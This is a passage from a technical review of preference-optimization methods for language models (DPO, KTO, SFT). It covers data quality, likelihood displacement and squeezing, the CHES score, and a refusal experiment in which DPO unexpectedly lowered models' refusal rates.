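| MT-Bench, judged conversation | 7B | 5.5 | 6.0 |
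| Code, noisy pairs | 15B | 70.1 | 62.8 |
| Code, cleaned pairs | 15B | 74.4 | 73.8 |

Most of these gaps are small for the size of the test. KTO's lead in web search is 15 questions for the smaller model and 6 for the larger. The case for KTO is somewhat stronger because it improved both models over SFT, while DPO made both worse.

Scores varied enough across the repeated math runs that a single run could easily mislead. KTO scored 48.9, 51.3 and 53.2, and its lowest score was below two of DPO's three. SFT beat both methods, with a mean of 54.4. For a 3-billion-parameter model, DPO scored 16.5 with one seed and 12.4 with another, while KTO's only run scored 15.3.

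Two more comparisons of DPO and KTO also gave mixed results. When Nechnech and colleagues built the data for both methods from the same pool of programs, the results were within 1.2 points of each other on seven scores, with KTO ahead on five. But Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) dropped KTO from *Decomposing the Delta* because DPO consistently beat it on reasoning tasks in their preliminary runs.

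The noisy code pairs produced the largest gap in DPO's favor, even though Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO for noisy data. The kind of noise probably explains this. Only 45.1% of the chosen programs and 23.1% of the rejected ones were correct. In 26.2% of pairs, the chosen program worked and the rejected one failed. The order was therefore wrong in only about 4% of pairs, but about half the pairs contained two broken programs. DPO only ranks the chosen program above the rejected one, while splitting the pairs for KTO labels every chosen program as good. More than half of KTO's "desirable" examples were bad code, and it left the model 9 points below its starting score of 72.0.

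Liu and colleagues cleaned the data by choosing the program that passed the most self-written tests and rejecting one that passed few. They also attached a test to each program, so the pair's label matched an actual pass or failure. KTO then came within a point of DPO on HumanEval and matched it on the stricter HumanEval+, at 66.5. A developer splitting pairs for KTO should first check a sample of the chosen responses to see whether they are good in their own right.

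### What else could explain the differences

Learning rate is the most obvious confound. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO's best rate is usually 2 to 10 times DPO's, but in most of their experiments they used DPO's default for all methods, which they say handicapped KTO. Liu and colleagues also gave both methods the same rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷. But a rate that is too low can't explain why KTO failed on their noisy data, because it would have left the model close to where it started.

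Guo and colleagues did better by tuning β, but a full comparison would tune β and the learning rate together. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) did this with at least six values of β for each loss and four learning rates for each value. Even then, the best settings may apply only to one model. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports that the ranking of training settings varied across five model sizes in the Qwen3 family.

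Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before preference optimization also affects the comparison. Ethayarajh and colleagues found KTO competitive with DPO when both followed SFT, in models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. Without SFT, KTO did significantly better on Llama-7B and Llama-30B, but not on any of the Pythia models. SFT can also hide a shortage of good examples. In these experiments, it trained the model on some of the chosen responses, so the model had already learned from answers that a later cut might remove.

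Part of KTO's advantage without SFT comes from answer length. DPO made the models ramble and invent whole conversations, while KTO kept answers about as long as before. GPT-4 was instructed to consider conciseness when judging answers, so a model would lose comparisons for rambling alone. Guo and colleagues saw a similar pattern on Anthropic-HH, where KTO won more often than DPO and gave answers of a more reasonable length.

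None of these comparisons combines a full search over both settings, several seeds and a control for the amount of data. Developers have no strong reason to switch to KTO if they already have clean pairs, or to pay for pairs if they have only single labels.

### Better good answers or a wider gap

Developers can improve a set of preference pairs by widening the gap in quality, either with better chosen responses or with worse rejected ones. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, separated the two effects. They used a reward model to sort five answers to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts into quality tiers, then used DPO to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model, on different combinations of tiers. Each score is the average of three runs on a version of AlpacaEval 2 that corrects for response length. Before DPO, the model scored 12.7.

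| Chosen | Rejected | Gap in reward score | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 7.6 | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 4.0 | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 3.3 | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 2.3 | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 5.3 | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 4.4 | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 3.6 | 25.8 |

Using the best answers as the chosen responses, with a gap of 2.3, worked better than using the second-best answers with a gap of 5.3. In a further experiment, Pan and colleagues improved the chosen responses while keeping the gap almost constant, which added 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap with the same chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4. However, GSM8K scores stayed between 78.6 and 80.8 for every combination in the table. The benefit of improving the chosen responses is clearest for conversation, and the experiment gives little reason to expect it in math.

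*AIR* (2025) reports a similar result. With the distribution of score gaps held constant, training on pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 gave better results than training on pairs where it scored 6 or less, by 9.35 points overall and 17.1 on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user prompts.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, provide a possible explanation. In their analysis, a DPO step raises an answer's probability if the answer wins more comparisons than the model predicts. The rise is proportional to this difference and to how often the answer appears in the data. At the start of training, the model predicts a 50% chance for every comparison, so a mediocre answer that beats poor ones 80% of the time gets the same push as an excellent answer that beats good ones 80% of the time, if both appear equally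 often.

Pan and colleagues also derive the model that minimizes the DPO loss, assuming that chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × [π_w(y|x)/π_l(y|x)]^(1/β),

where π_w and π_l are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses. They read this as showing that chosen quality sets the limit on performance. An answer that appears only among the rejected responses does end up with zero probability. But the formula otherwise treats the two sides alike, since doubling an answer's frequency among the chosen responses has the same effect as halving it among the rejected ones. The experiments are stronger evidence than the formula. Kim's and Pan's teams also share two members, which makes *AIR* the more independent confirmation.

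Some researchers favor a wider score gap between the chosen and rejected responses. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) compared sets of 5,000 pairs and found that training on pairs with a gap of 3 or more consistently worked better than training on pairs with a gap of 1 or 2. A wide gap makes it less likely that the judge mistakenly ranked the worse response higher. But selecting for wide gaps can also select better chosen responses, and this comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

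In *GapPO*, Chang, Sun and colleagues keep all the pairs and weight each by the gap between its two scores, so a pair scored 4.8 and 1.2 counts 12 times as much as one scored 3.2 and 2.9. They report better results than four other losses, which don't include DPO.

*Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) argues the opposite, that better rejected responses keep pairs informative because DPO gives a pair less weight when its margin is large. This effect can only matter later in training, because every pair starts with a margin of zero, however different its two answers are.

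### Learning from pairs of weak answers

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) shows that answers from a weaker model can help train a stronger one, so the quality of the chosen answers isn't all that matters. A small demonstration started with a model that wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO with three-heading answers chosen over two-heading answers raised it to 81.1, as the model turned nearly every word into a heading. DPO had taught the model to prefer more headings over fewer, and it went far beyond any example in the data.

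Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to the whole preference stage of Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Qwen 2.5 3B generated all the chosen responses and Qwen 2.5 1.5B all the rejected ones. The method needs no labels because it assumes the larger model's response is better, which matched GPT-4o's judgment 80.5% of the time. Training on these pairs raised the model's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Tülu's original preference data, which used much larger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o judgments, produced an average of 63.0.

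Geng and colleagues trained a model on pairs that prefer one model's answers over another's, using all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, to find out what makes such pairs useful. Performance rose with the average quality gap between chosen and rejected responses up to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then leveled off. Improving the chosen responses helped until they were about as good as the trained model's own answers, and added little after that. Two pairings made the model worse, those where the 72B model's answers were chosen over the 32B model's and over the 14B model's. The log probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell in these runs, and Geng and colleagues suspect that training was suppressing answers better than the model's own.

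These findings seem to conflict with those of Pan and colleagues, who started from the same model. Much of the difference may come from the choice of benchmark. Geng and colleagues averaged 11 tests, mostly of knowledge, reasoning or code, and Pan and colleagues also saw smaller effects on those kinds of tests. On AlpacaEval 2 alone, Geng's three weak datasets gave scores from 15.8 to 36.1. The gaps in Pan's pairs may also all have been wide enough to be on the plateau, although the two teams used different scales.

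A sensible policy that fits both sets of results is to collect chosen responses at least as good as the model's own and rejected responses that are clearly worse. After that, money is better spent on improving the chosen responses, especially if the goal is better conversation.

Lee and colleagues also found that weak pairs help. They trained Nemotron-8B on math solutions from two weaker models, with the 7B model's solutions chosen over the 3B model's. DPO on these pairs improved its math scores about as much as DPO with solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, while SFT on the 7B model's solutions made it worse. When they kept the 3B model's responses as the rejected ones and took the chosen ones from stronger sources, math results hardly changed, but science and code results steadily improved. This experiment can't separate the effect of the chosen responses' quality from the effect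 of the gap between chosen and rejected responses, because both increased together.

SFT depends much more than DPO on the absolute quality of its examples. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports that SFT on UltraFeedback's ordinary chosen responses gave two models AlpacaEval win rates below 3%, while DPO's ranged from 4.7% to 16.8%. When Pan and colleagues used the best-tier answers, SFT scored 35.8, close to the 37.6 from DPO with rejected responses freshly sampled from the model being trained. Rejected responses therefore matter most when a developer can't get good answers that are clearly better than the model's own.

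Even the correctness of final answers mattered less than expected. Lee and colleagues built four sets of pairs from the same 3,500 math problems, covering every combination of correct and incorrect solutions. All four raised the average math score, from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0. Preferring correct solutions over incorrect ones worked best, but the reverse also helped. Because the differences are small, the results support only the general conclusion that a model can learn something about reasoning from a pair even when the label favors the wrong final answer.

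Lee and colleagues could also use fewer pairs if they chose them well. A language model rated every solution, and they kept the pairs with the largest differences in quality. Training on 5,000 of these pairs matched or beat training on all 16,500. The most reliable criterion was whether each step followed from the one before. This selection reduces training computation by about 70% but doesn't reduce the labeling, because the language model had to rate all the pairs before any could be discarded.

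## Predicting when the chosen response will lose probability

A developer who can predict which pairs will lower the chosen response's probability can repair or remove them before training. The warning signs are that the two responses share text, that the model represents them similarly, and that the model was already very unlikely to write the rejected response.

### What counts as likelihood displacement

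Razin and colleagues define likelihood displacement by comparing the model before and after preference training on a dataset D. Displacement has occurred if the loss on D has fallen and

(1/|D|) Σ log π_after(y_w|x) < (1/|D|) Σ log π_before(y_w|x),

where the sums run over all the pairs in D. They also apply the comparison to one pair at a time.

The dataset version averages the change in log-probability over the chosen responses, so it can hide a lot of variation. If one chosen response gains 5 and another loses 9, the average change is −2, and the dataset counts as displaced even though half its chosen responses became more likely. Long responses also dominate the average, because a fall of 0.02 per token lowers a 500-token response by 10 but a 50-token response by only 1. "Before" means the start of preference training, so a response that SFT raised by 30 and DPO then lowered by 10 counts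 as displaced, even though it is still far more likely than it was in the original model.

Other papers use "likelihood displacement" differently. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) uses it only for a stronger effect, in which the probabilities of both responses go to zero. *Gradient-Gated DPO* distinguishes a general fall in both log probabilities from "squeezing", where probability concentrates on the outputs the model already favors, and from "valley collapse", where the probabilities of already unlikely outputs fall disproportionately far. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* treats "squeezing" and "likelihood displacement" as synonyms. Treating squeezing as one possible cause of displacement is clearer, because the chosen response can also lose probability for other reasons.

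DPO can lower the probability of the chosen response, an effect called displacement, because its loss constrains only the margin between the chosen and rejected responses. To counteract this, *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a term that conserves the total probability of the two responses. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. To first order, DPO lowers the chosen response's probability when the inner product g_w·g_l exceeds the squared norm ‖g_w‖², so predicting displacement requires knowing what makes the inner product large.

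### Text that both responses share

Two responses to the same prompt often share words. Yuan and colleagues analyze the simplest case, in which the responses have the same length and differ in a single token somewhere before the end. They calculate how one DPO step affects each token of the chosen response, in a simplified model whose adjustable parameters are the logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities.

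Before the differing token, nothing changes. The two responses have the same tokens in the same context, so the upward and downward pushes cancel.

At the differing token, the chosen word becomes more likely. Its log probability rises in proportion to 1 − p_w + p_l, where p_w and p_l are the probabilities of the chosen and rejected words at that position. (Yuan and colleagues print the two probabilities with the opposite signs, but neither version can be negative.)

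The chosen and rejected responses can share the same words after the token where they differ, but the model predicts those words from different contexts. Suppose the chosen response is "Positive sentiment" and the rejected response is "Negative sentiment", and the model gives "sentiment" a probability of 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.6 after "Negative". The gradient of a token's log probability with respect to its logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. The chosen response therefore pushes the logit of "sentiment" up by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the rejected response pushes it down by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If both pushes act on the same logit, the net push is downward, and "sentiment" becomes less likely even in the chosen response.

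If only two tokens are possible at that position, the log probability of "sentiment" in the chosen response falls by 0.06 per unit of step size. If the model gave "Positive" a probability of 0.9 and "Negative" 0.1, the log probability of "Positive" rises by 1 − 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.2. Three shared tokens like "sentiment" would offset 0.18 of this gain, and a fourth would bring the loss to 0.24, making the whole chosen response less likely.

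The result assumes that the model gives the shared words higher probability after the chosen word than after the rejected one. If the two probabilities in the example were swapped, "sentiment" would gain 0.24 instead of losing 0.06. The assumption is plausible after SFT on the chosen responses, because SFT trained the model on the shared ending only in the chosen context.

Yuan and colleagues tested the analysis on GPT-2 small, using their tweet dataset with the answers written in four formats.

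| Format | Chosen response for a positive tweet | Chosen log probability |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | Positive. | Rose |
| Short suffix | Positive sentiment. | Fell |
| Long suffix | Positive sentiment based on my judgement. | Fell further |
| Prefix and suffix | It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement. | Fell |

The gradients behaved as the analysis predicts. When each response was a single token, the cosine similarity of the chosen and rejected gradients soon became negative and stayed negative. With a suffix, it was positive, and higher for the long suffix than for the short one. Yuan and colleagues also compared the gradients token by token in the format with a prefix and a suffix. The gradients of "positive" and "negative" had a negative inner product, while the gradients of some words shared by both responses had a cosine similarity close to 1.

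The comparison between short and long suffixes is good evidence that a longer shared ending makes the chosen response lose more probability, because little else changed. It is weaker evidence for the assumption that the model is more confident in the ending after the chosen word. In the tweet data, the same ending follows "Positive" in some chosen responses and "Negative" in others, so there is no obvious reason SFT would produce this difference in confidence. DPO might create it by raising the ending's probability after the chosen word and lowering it after the rejected one. The first-order calculation also had the wrong sign for the short suffix, where the chosen response's probability fell.

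The chosen response is most likely to lose probability when the rejected response is an edited copy of it, such as a math solution with one wrong number introduced near the start. If the two responses differ only in their last token, there is no shared text after the difference to lose probability.

### Similar embeddings

Shared text can't be the whole explanation, because the chosen response can lose probability even when each response is a single token. Razin and colleagues explain this by looking at how a language model computes its probabilities. The network turns the prompt into a vector h, called the hidden embedding. Each token z in the vocabulary also has a vector W_z, called its unembedding. The token's logit is the inner product W_z·h, so tokens whose unembeddings point in the same direction as h are the most likely.

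For a single pair of one-token responses, Razin and colleagues treat both h and the unembeddings as directly trainable. Writing W_w and W_l for the unembeddings of the chosen and rejected tokens, their theorem says that the log probability of the chosen token changes at a rate proportional to

(W_w − W̄)·(W_w − W_l) + (1 − p_w + p_l)‖h‖²,

where W̄ is the average unembedding of the whole vocabulary, weighted by each token's current probability. The second term comes from moving the unembeddings and is never negative. The first comes from moving h, and it can be negative. This is more likely when W_w and W_l are similar, and when other probable tokens have unembeddings that align with the difference W_w − W_l.

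The same difference determines which tokens gain probability. Training moves h in the direction W_w − W_l, so tokens whose vectors point that way rise most, whether or not they mean the same as the chosen token.

A small example shows how the opposite of the chosen answer can gain probability. The vocabulary has only three words, each with a two-dimensional unembedding. The first coordinate represents agreement and the second represents emphasis. The hidden embedding is (−0.1, −0.6). In the training pair, "No" is the chosen response and "Never" is the rejected one. The table gives each word's change in log probability per unit of step size.

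| Word | Unembedding | Probability | Change from moving the unembeddings | Change from moving h | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (−3, 0) | 0.58 | +0.20 | −0.85 | −0.65 |
| Never (rejected) | (−4, 3) | 0.11 | −0.54 | −10.85 | −11.39 |
| Yes | (3, 0) | 0.32 | −0.17 | +5.15 | +4.98 |

"No" and "Never" both express disagreement, so subtracting one from the other removes most of what they have in common. The difference, (1, −3), points away from emphasis and slightly toward agreement. Moving h in that direction reduces the loss by lowering "Never" a great deal, but it also lowers "No" and raises "Yes".

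Razin and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They used prompts from Persona, a dataset of statements, and had each model reply with one token to show whether it agreed. After one pass of SFT on the preferred tokens, they trained each model with DPO on a single random prompt. They repeated this with ten prompts for each pair of tokens. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over the ten runs.

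| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen token | Notable gains by tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | None |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes, yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | None |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

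Researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, conflicts between training examples, long responses or the SFT stage. This experiment rules out all of these as necessary causes. The models were large enough to learn one answer to one prompt, and Razin and colleagues saw similar falls in probability in models that had skipped SFT and when they used IPO instead of DPO.

The similarity in meaning between the chosen and rejected tokens was a better predictor of which tokens gained probability than of how far the chosen token fell. When the two were near-synonyms, tokens with the opposite meaning gained. But the chosen token's largest fall in Llama came from training it to prefer "Yes" to "No", which are opposites. This is consistent with the theorem, because variants such as "yes" probably align with the difference between "Yes" and "No" about as well as "Yes" itself does, and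 so compete with it for probability.

Adding more prompts can make the fall worse. For single-token responses, Razin and colleagues show that another pair affects the chosen token of prompt x in proportion to the inner product of the two prompts' hidden embeddings, multiplied by

[1 if both pairs prefer the same token] − [1 if the other pair rejects x's chosen token] + p(other rejected token|x) − p(other chosen token|x).

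In one part of Persona, every inner product between two prompts was positive in all three models, so the sign of this factor determines whether training on one prompt raises or lowers the probability of another's chosen response. Suppose x's chosen token is "Yes", and after x the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 and "No" 0.2. A different prompt with "No" chosen over "Yes" has a factor of −1 + 0.7 − 0.2 = −0.5, which strongly lowers the probability of "Yes" after x. This happens in the tweet dataset. A pair that doesn't include "Yes" can also lower its probability. If the other prompt has "Maybe" chosen over "Never", and these have probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02 after x, the factor is −0.06. One such pair has little effect, but a large dataset may contain thousands of them.

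### Pushing down an answer that is already unlikely

Ren and Sutherland (2024) found in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that DPO training made nearly every response they tracked less likely, including paraphrases of the chosen response and answers to other questions. Because probabilities must sum to one, some other responses must have become more likely.

Their answer is the squeezing effect, which follows from the softmax function. Suppose a gradient step of size s lowers the log probability of token y. The logit of y falls by s(1 − p_y), and the logit of every other token i rises by s × p_i. The most probable of these other tokens therefore gets the largest increase. If it is far ahead of the rest, it gains probability from them as well as from y.

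The table shows the effect of one step of size 1 on four tokens. In the last column, the step also raises C with equal weight, as DPO would if C were the chosen token.

| Token | Before | Lower D | Lower A | Lower D and raise C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.803 | 0.595 | 0.610 |
| B | 0.200 | 0.139 | 0.280 | 0.174 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.056 | 0.113 | 0.213 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.003 |

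Lowering D, the least likely token, frees less than 0.01 of probability, yet A gains 0.10. Nearly all of that gain comes from B and C, which the training step didn't target. Lowering A instead raises all three other tokens. This difference may help explain why on-policy data often work better in DPO. A model usually samples answers to which it assigns fairly high probability, and lowering those answers spreads probability out instead of concentrating it.

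Ren and Sutherland prove that lowering a token's probability always raises that of the most likely other token. They present their other claims as tendencies, including the claim that the effect is worse when the rejected token is less likely. In this example, lowering B would raise A's probability to 0.88, higher than lowering D does, but C would lose a smaller fraction of its probability.

DPO's own weight offers limited protection because it depends on the margin, not on how improbable the rejected response is. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports a similar problem in models that process images and text, where squeezing occurs when the rejected response is an "easy negative", one the model already separates well from the chosen response. The loss on such a pair is small, but the remaining gradient can still do damage.

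To look for squeezing in practice, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they measured the log probability of many kinds of response during training. The log probability of the chosen response rose at first and then fell, though more slowly than that of its paraphrases. The log probability of the rejected response fell faster than that of its paraphrases. Training was therefore pushing the chosen response up and the rejected response down, as intended, on top of a general decline. The decline was faster in models that had been through more SFT. The theory predicts this because SFT makes the model's predictions more concentrated.

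Ren and Sutherland also found where some of the probability went. At each position in the chosen response, they recorded the log probability of the model's most likely token, and added these up. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, a larger gain than SFT had given the chosen response itself. The model's predictions had therefore become much more concentrated, as squeezing would make them. This doesn't mean that any particular answer became more likely, because the most likely tokens at successive positions need not form a sentence. They suggest that such concentration leads models to repeat phrases.

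### Fine-tuning on both responses first

If the trouble comes from lowering the probability of answers that are already improbable, one remedy is to make the rejected responses more probable before DPO begins. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned one model on both the chosen and the rejected responses for two passes, and another on the chosen responses only. They then trained both with DPO in the same way and used two language models to compare the answers the trained models produced.

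| Passes of DPO | Win rate of the model tuned on both, judged by ChatGPT | Judged by Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Before DPO, the model that had also been trained on the rejected responses was slightly worse. After DPO, it was better. As the theory predicts, the log probabilities of other responses fell more slowly, and those of the most likely tokens rose less.

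The size of the benefit is uncertain because the judges disagree by up to 14 points. The model tuned on both responses was also trained on twice as many examples during SFT, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of making the rejected responses more likely. A control with the same number of additional good responses would help separate that effect from the effect of more training examples.

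The remedy makes most sense when the rejected responses are acceptable answers that were just less preferred, which Ren and Sutherland point out is often the case. If the rejected responses are toxic or dangerous, the first stage would teach the model to write them, and DPO would then have to remove that behavior completely.

A developer can check for the risk of squeezing without any extra training, because DPO already requires the reference model's log probability for every rejected response. Dividing each log probability by the number of tokens in the response shows which rejected responses were improbable from the start. If a high share were, that is a reason to sample new rejected responses from the model.

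### Why single-token pairs behave well in one proof and badly in another

Yuan and colleagues prove that DPO raises the probability of the chosen response when each response is a single token, while Razin and colleagues prove that DPO can lower it. Both results hold because the proofs make different assumptions about which parts of the model can change.

| Analysis | Hidden embedding | Pushes included | Effect on the chosen token |
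|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, single token | Frozen | Both | Rises |
| Ren and Sutherland, squeezing | Frozen | Downward only | Usually falls, unless it is the most likely token |
| Razin and colleagues, special case | Frozen | Both | Never falls |
| Razin and colleagues, main theorem | Trainable | Both | Can fall |

Yuan and colleagues train only the model's last layer and assume that the model spreads its probability evenly over M tokens. The inner product of the two gradients is then −‖h‖²/M. This is negative, so lowering the rejected token's probability raises the chosen token's. Razin and colleagues show that the result doesn't require an even spread. With h frozen, only the term (1 − p_w + p_l)‖h‖² remains, and it is never negative, whatever the probabilities. In the three-word example, freezing h would turn the fall of 0.65 for "No" into a rise of 0.20.

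The same result limits what squeezing can explain. When the chosen and rejected tokens follow exactly the same text, the upward push on one cancels the squeezing that the downward push on the other would cause. In the last column of the four-token table, for example, C's probability more than doubles while A's falls. Razin and colleagues conclude that squeezing can't fully account for displacement. Ren and Sutherland accept that the pushes cancel in identical contexts, but argue that squeezing still dominates when the contexts are dissimilar. In long responses, the contexts differ at every position after the first differing token, so squeezing may well contribute there. Ren and Sutherland left how the two pushes interact in that case to future work. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, describes squeezing more narrowly as the result of badly applied gradient ascent.

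The experiments are harder to reconcile than the proofs. The single-token format raised the probability of the chosen response in GPT-2 small, while single-token pairs from Persona lowered it in all three larger models. Frozen embeddings can't explain this if the networks were learning in both cases. One difference is that SFT had left most of the Persona tokens with probabilities above 0.95, so they had almost no room to rise. But Gemma's "No" started at 0.65 and still fell. The studies also used different models, words and numbers of prompts, and any of these could matter. Developers therefore can't assume that a one-word chosen response will keep its probability.

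### The CHES score

Razin and colleagues extend their theorem to longer responses and derive a score, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). It measures how strongly a pair is likely to lower the probability of its chosen response.

Let H_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected response. Then

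CHES = H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖².

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. The formula has the same shape as the condition for DPO to cause this fall, g_w·g_l − ‖g_w‖² > 0, with summed embeddings in place of gradients. The full theorem multiplies each inner product between two embeddings by a coefficient between −2 and 2, which depends on the model's predictions at those two positions. Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients were mostly positive in the models and datasets they examined, so they set every coefficient to one. The score also leaves out the unembeddings, which matter most for very short responses.

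Computing CHES takes one forward pass over the dataset and no gradients. The developer runs the prompt with the chosen response through the model and saves the final-layer vector at each position that predicts a response token. These positions run from the last prompt token to the second-to-last response token. Adding up the vectors gives H_w, and doing the same with the rejected response gives H_l.

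For instance, suppose the embeddings for a two-token chosen response are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and those for a three-token rejected response are (1, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 1). The sums are (2, 1) and (4, 2), so the score is 10 − 5 = 5. Different models produce embeddings of different sizes, so the score is useful only for ranking pairs within a dataset, and the ranking has to be computed again for each new model.

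### Testing the score on small subsets

Razin and colleagues tested whether CHES identifies the pairs responsible for displacement. They scored every pair in UltraFeedback and took five subsets of 512 pairs: one from the lowest scores, one around each of the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and one from the highest scores. They trained a separate model on each subset with DPO and measured the average change in the log probability of its chosen responses. They ran each test three times.

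Razin and colleagues found the predicted order in every model they tried. The higher a subset's CHES scores, the more probability its chosen responses lost, and in the subsets with low scores the chosen responses gained probability. They also report similar results on AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset, and when training with IPO.

Two other measures of similarity did not predict the result in the same test. One was edit distance, the number of token changes needed to turn one response into the other, adjusted for length. Earlier work had linked small edit distances to displacement. The other was the inner product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings. The chosen responses gained probability in almost all of these subsets, and the few falls were small.

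Edit distance probably failed as a predictor because independently written answers to an UltraFeedback prompt are rarely similar enough for it to measure the overlap that makes the chosen response lose probability. This would explain the apparent conflict with the tweet experiment, where more shared text made the loss worse, since the tweet responses were identical except for one word. Edit distance may still be useful for datasets made by editing correct answers.

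Response length is a more serious complication, because the score tends to be high when the rejected response is longer. This happens because most hidden embeddings in a modern model point in broadly similar directions. With Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between embeddings from different responses were positive. If every embedding were the same vector of length 1, a pair with 100 chosen tokens and 300 rejected ones would score 100 × 300 − 100² = 20,000, while a pair with the lengths reversed would score 300 × 100 − 300² = −60,000.

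Some of this sensitivity to length may be appropriate. DPO sums log-probabilities over tokens, so a longer rejected response often has a larger gradient and a stronger effect on the chosen response. But neither of the measures compared with CHES was a simple difference in length, so the subset test doesn't show how much CHES adds to counting tokens. A developer can find out with little compute by ranking the same pairs by CHES and by difference in length, then training on the top 512 from each ranking.

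The length bias does more harm when filtering data, because removing pairs by their CHES scores would mostly discard those with short chosen responses and teach the model to write longer answers. Razin and colleagues therefore filtered data with a length-normalized version of CHES in their experiment on refusals. This version replaces the sums H_w and H_l with averages over tokens, so both pairs in the extreme case score zero. The two- and three-token responses above score 1.67 − 1.25 = 0.42.

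Razin and colleagues leave open whether filtering by CHES improves general instruction following. Discarding pairs also wastes feedback that cost money to collect. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) proposes keeping similar or ambiguous pairs and using them to judge small changes to the model, instead of training on them with a DPO-style loss. It favors changes that make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely.

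## Telling harmful losses of probability from harmless ones

Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as preferable as the chosen response, and catastrophic if they are substantially less preferable. In their one-word experiments, a shift from "Yes" to "yes" was benign, while a shift from "Sure" to "No" was catastrophic. The chosen response's log probability falls in both cases, so a developer also has to check what the model writes instead.

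### How a model can improve while the chosen response falls

Suppose the reference model gives an excellent answer and an acceptable one a probability of 0.5 each, and each makes up half of the chosen responses for that prompt. Training then raises the excellent answer's probability to 0.8. Its log probability rises by 0.47 and the acceptable answer's falls by 0.92, so the average log probability of the chosen responses falls by 0.22 even though the model has improved. If training had raised the acceptable answer to 0.8, the average would have fallen by the same amount.

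*From r to Q* (2024) shows that, over answers sampled from the reference model, the average of log π − log π_ref is minus the KL divergence between the reference and the trained model. This average is zero at the start of training and negative after any change, good or bad. Developers often make the reference model by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen responses. If SFT reproduced the distribution of those responses perfectly, their average log probability would have to fall during DPO. When Pythia 2.8B was trained with DPO on TL;DR, the chosen responses' implied reward fell if the model had gone through SFT first and stayed above zero if it hadn't. But Razin and colleagues saw the chosen responses lose probability in models that had skipped SFT, so SFT can't be the only cause.

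Probability can also move to paraphrases of the chosen response. Kim and colleagues found that one gradient step on a single pair raised the probability of responses similar in meaning to the chosen one and hardly affected that of an independently written response. Over longer training, though, Ren and Sutherland saw paraphrases lose probability faster than the chosen response itself. So when the chosen response loses probability, its paraphrases haven't necessarily gained it.

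A large fall in a response's probability may also come from very few tokens. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* found that DPO changed the log probability of most tokens by less than 2.5 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the token that fell most in a response typically lost about 10. One such token can make the whole response very improbable, even if the model would still write the rest. This is harmless if the token is an opening pleasantry that the model now skips, but it could matter a great deal if the token is "not".

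### The refusal experiment

Razin and colleagues tested whether displacement could make a model less safe even when it was trained only to be safer. They started with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests. For each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse, they sampled two answers from the model they were about to train. A judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred over non-refusals. If both answers had the same label, a reward model chose the preferred one. They trained each model with DPO on 85% of its prompts and kept the rest for testing.

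The models usually refused, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Most pairs therefore trained the model to prefer one refusal over another, much like preferring "No" to "Never".

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

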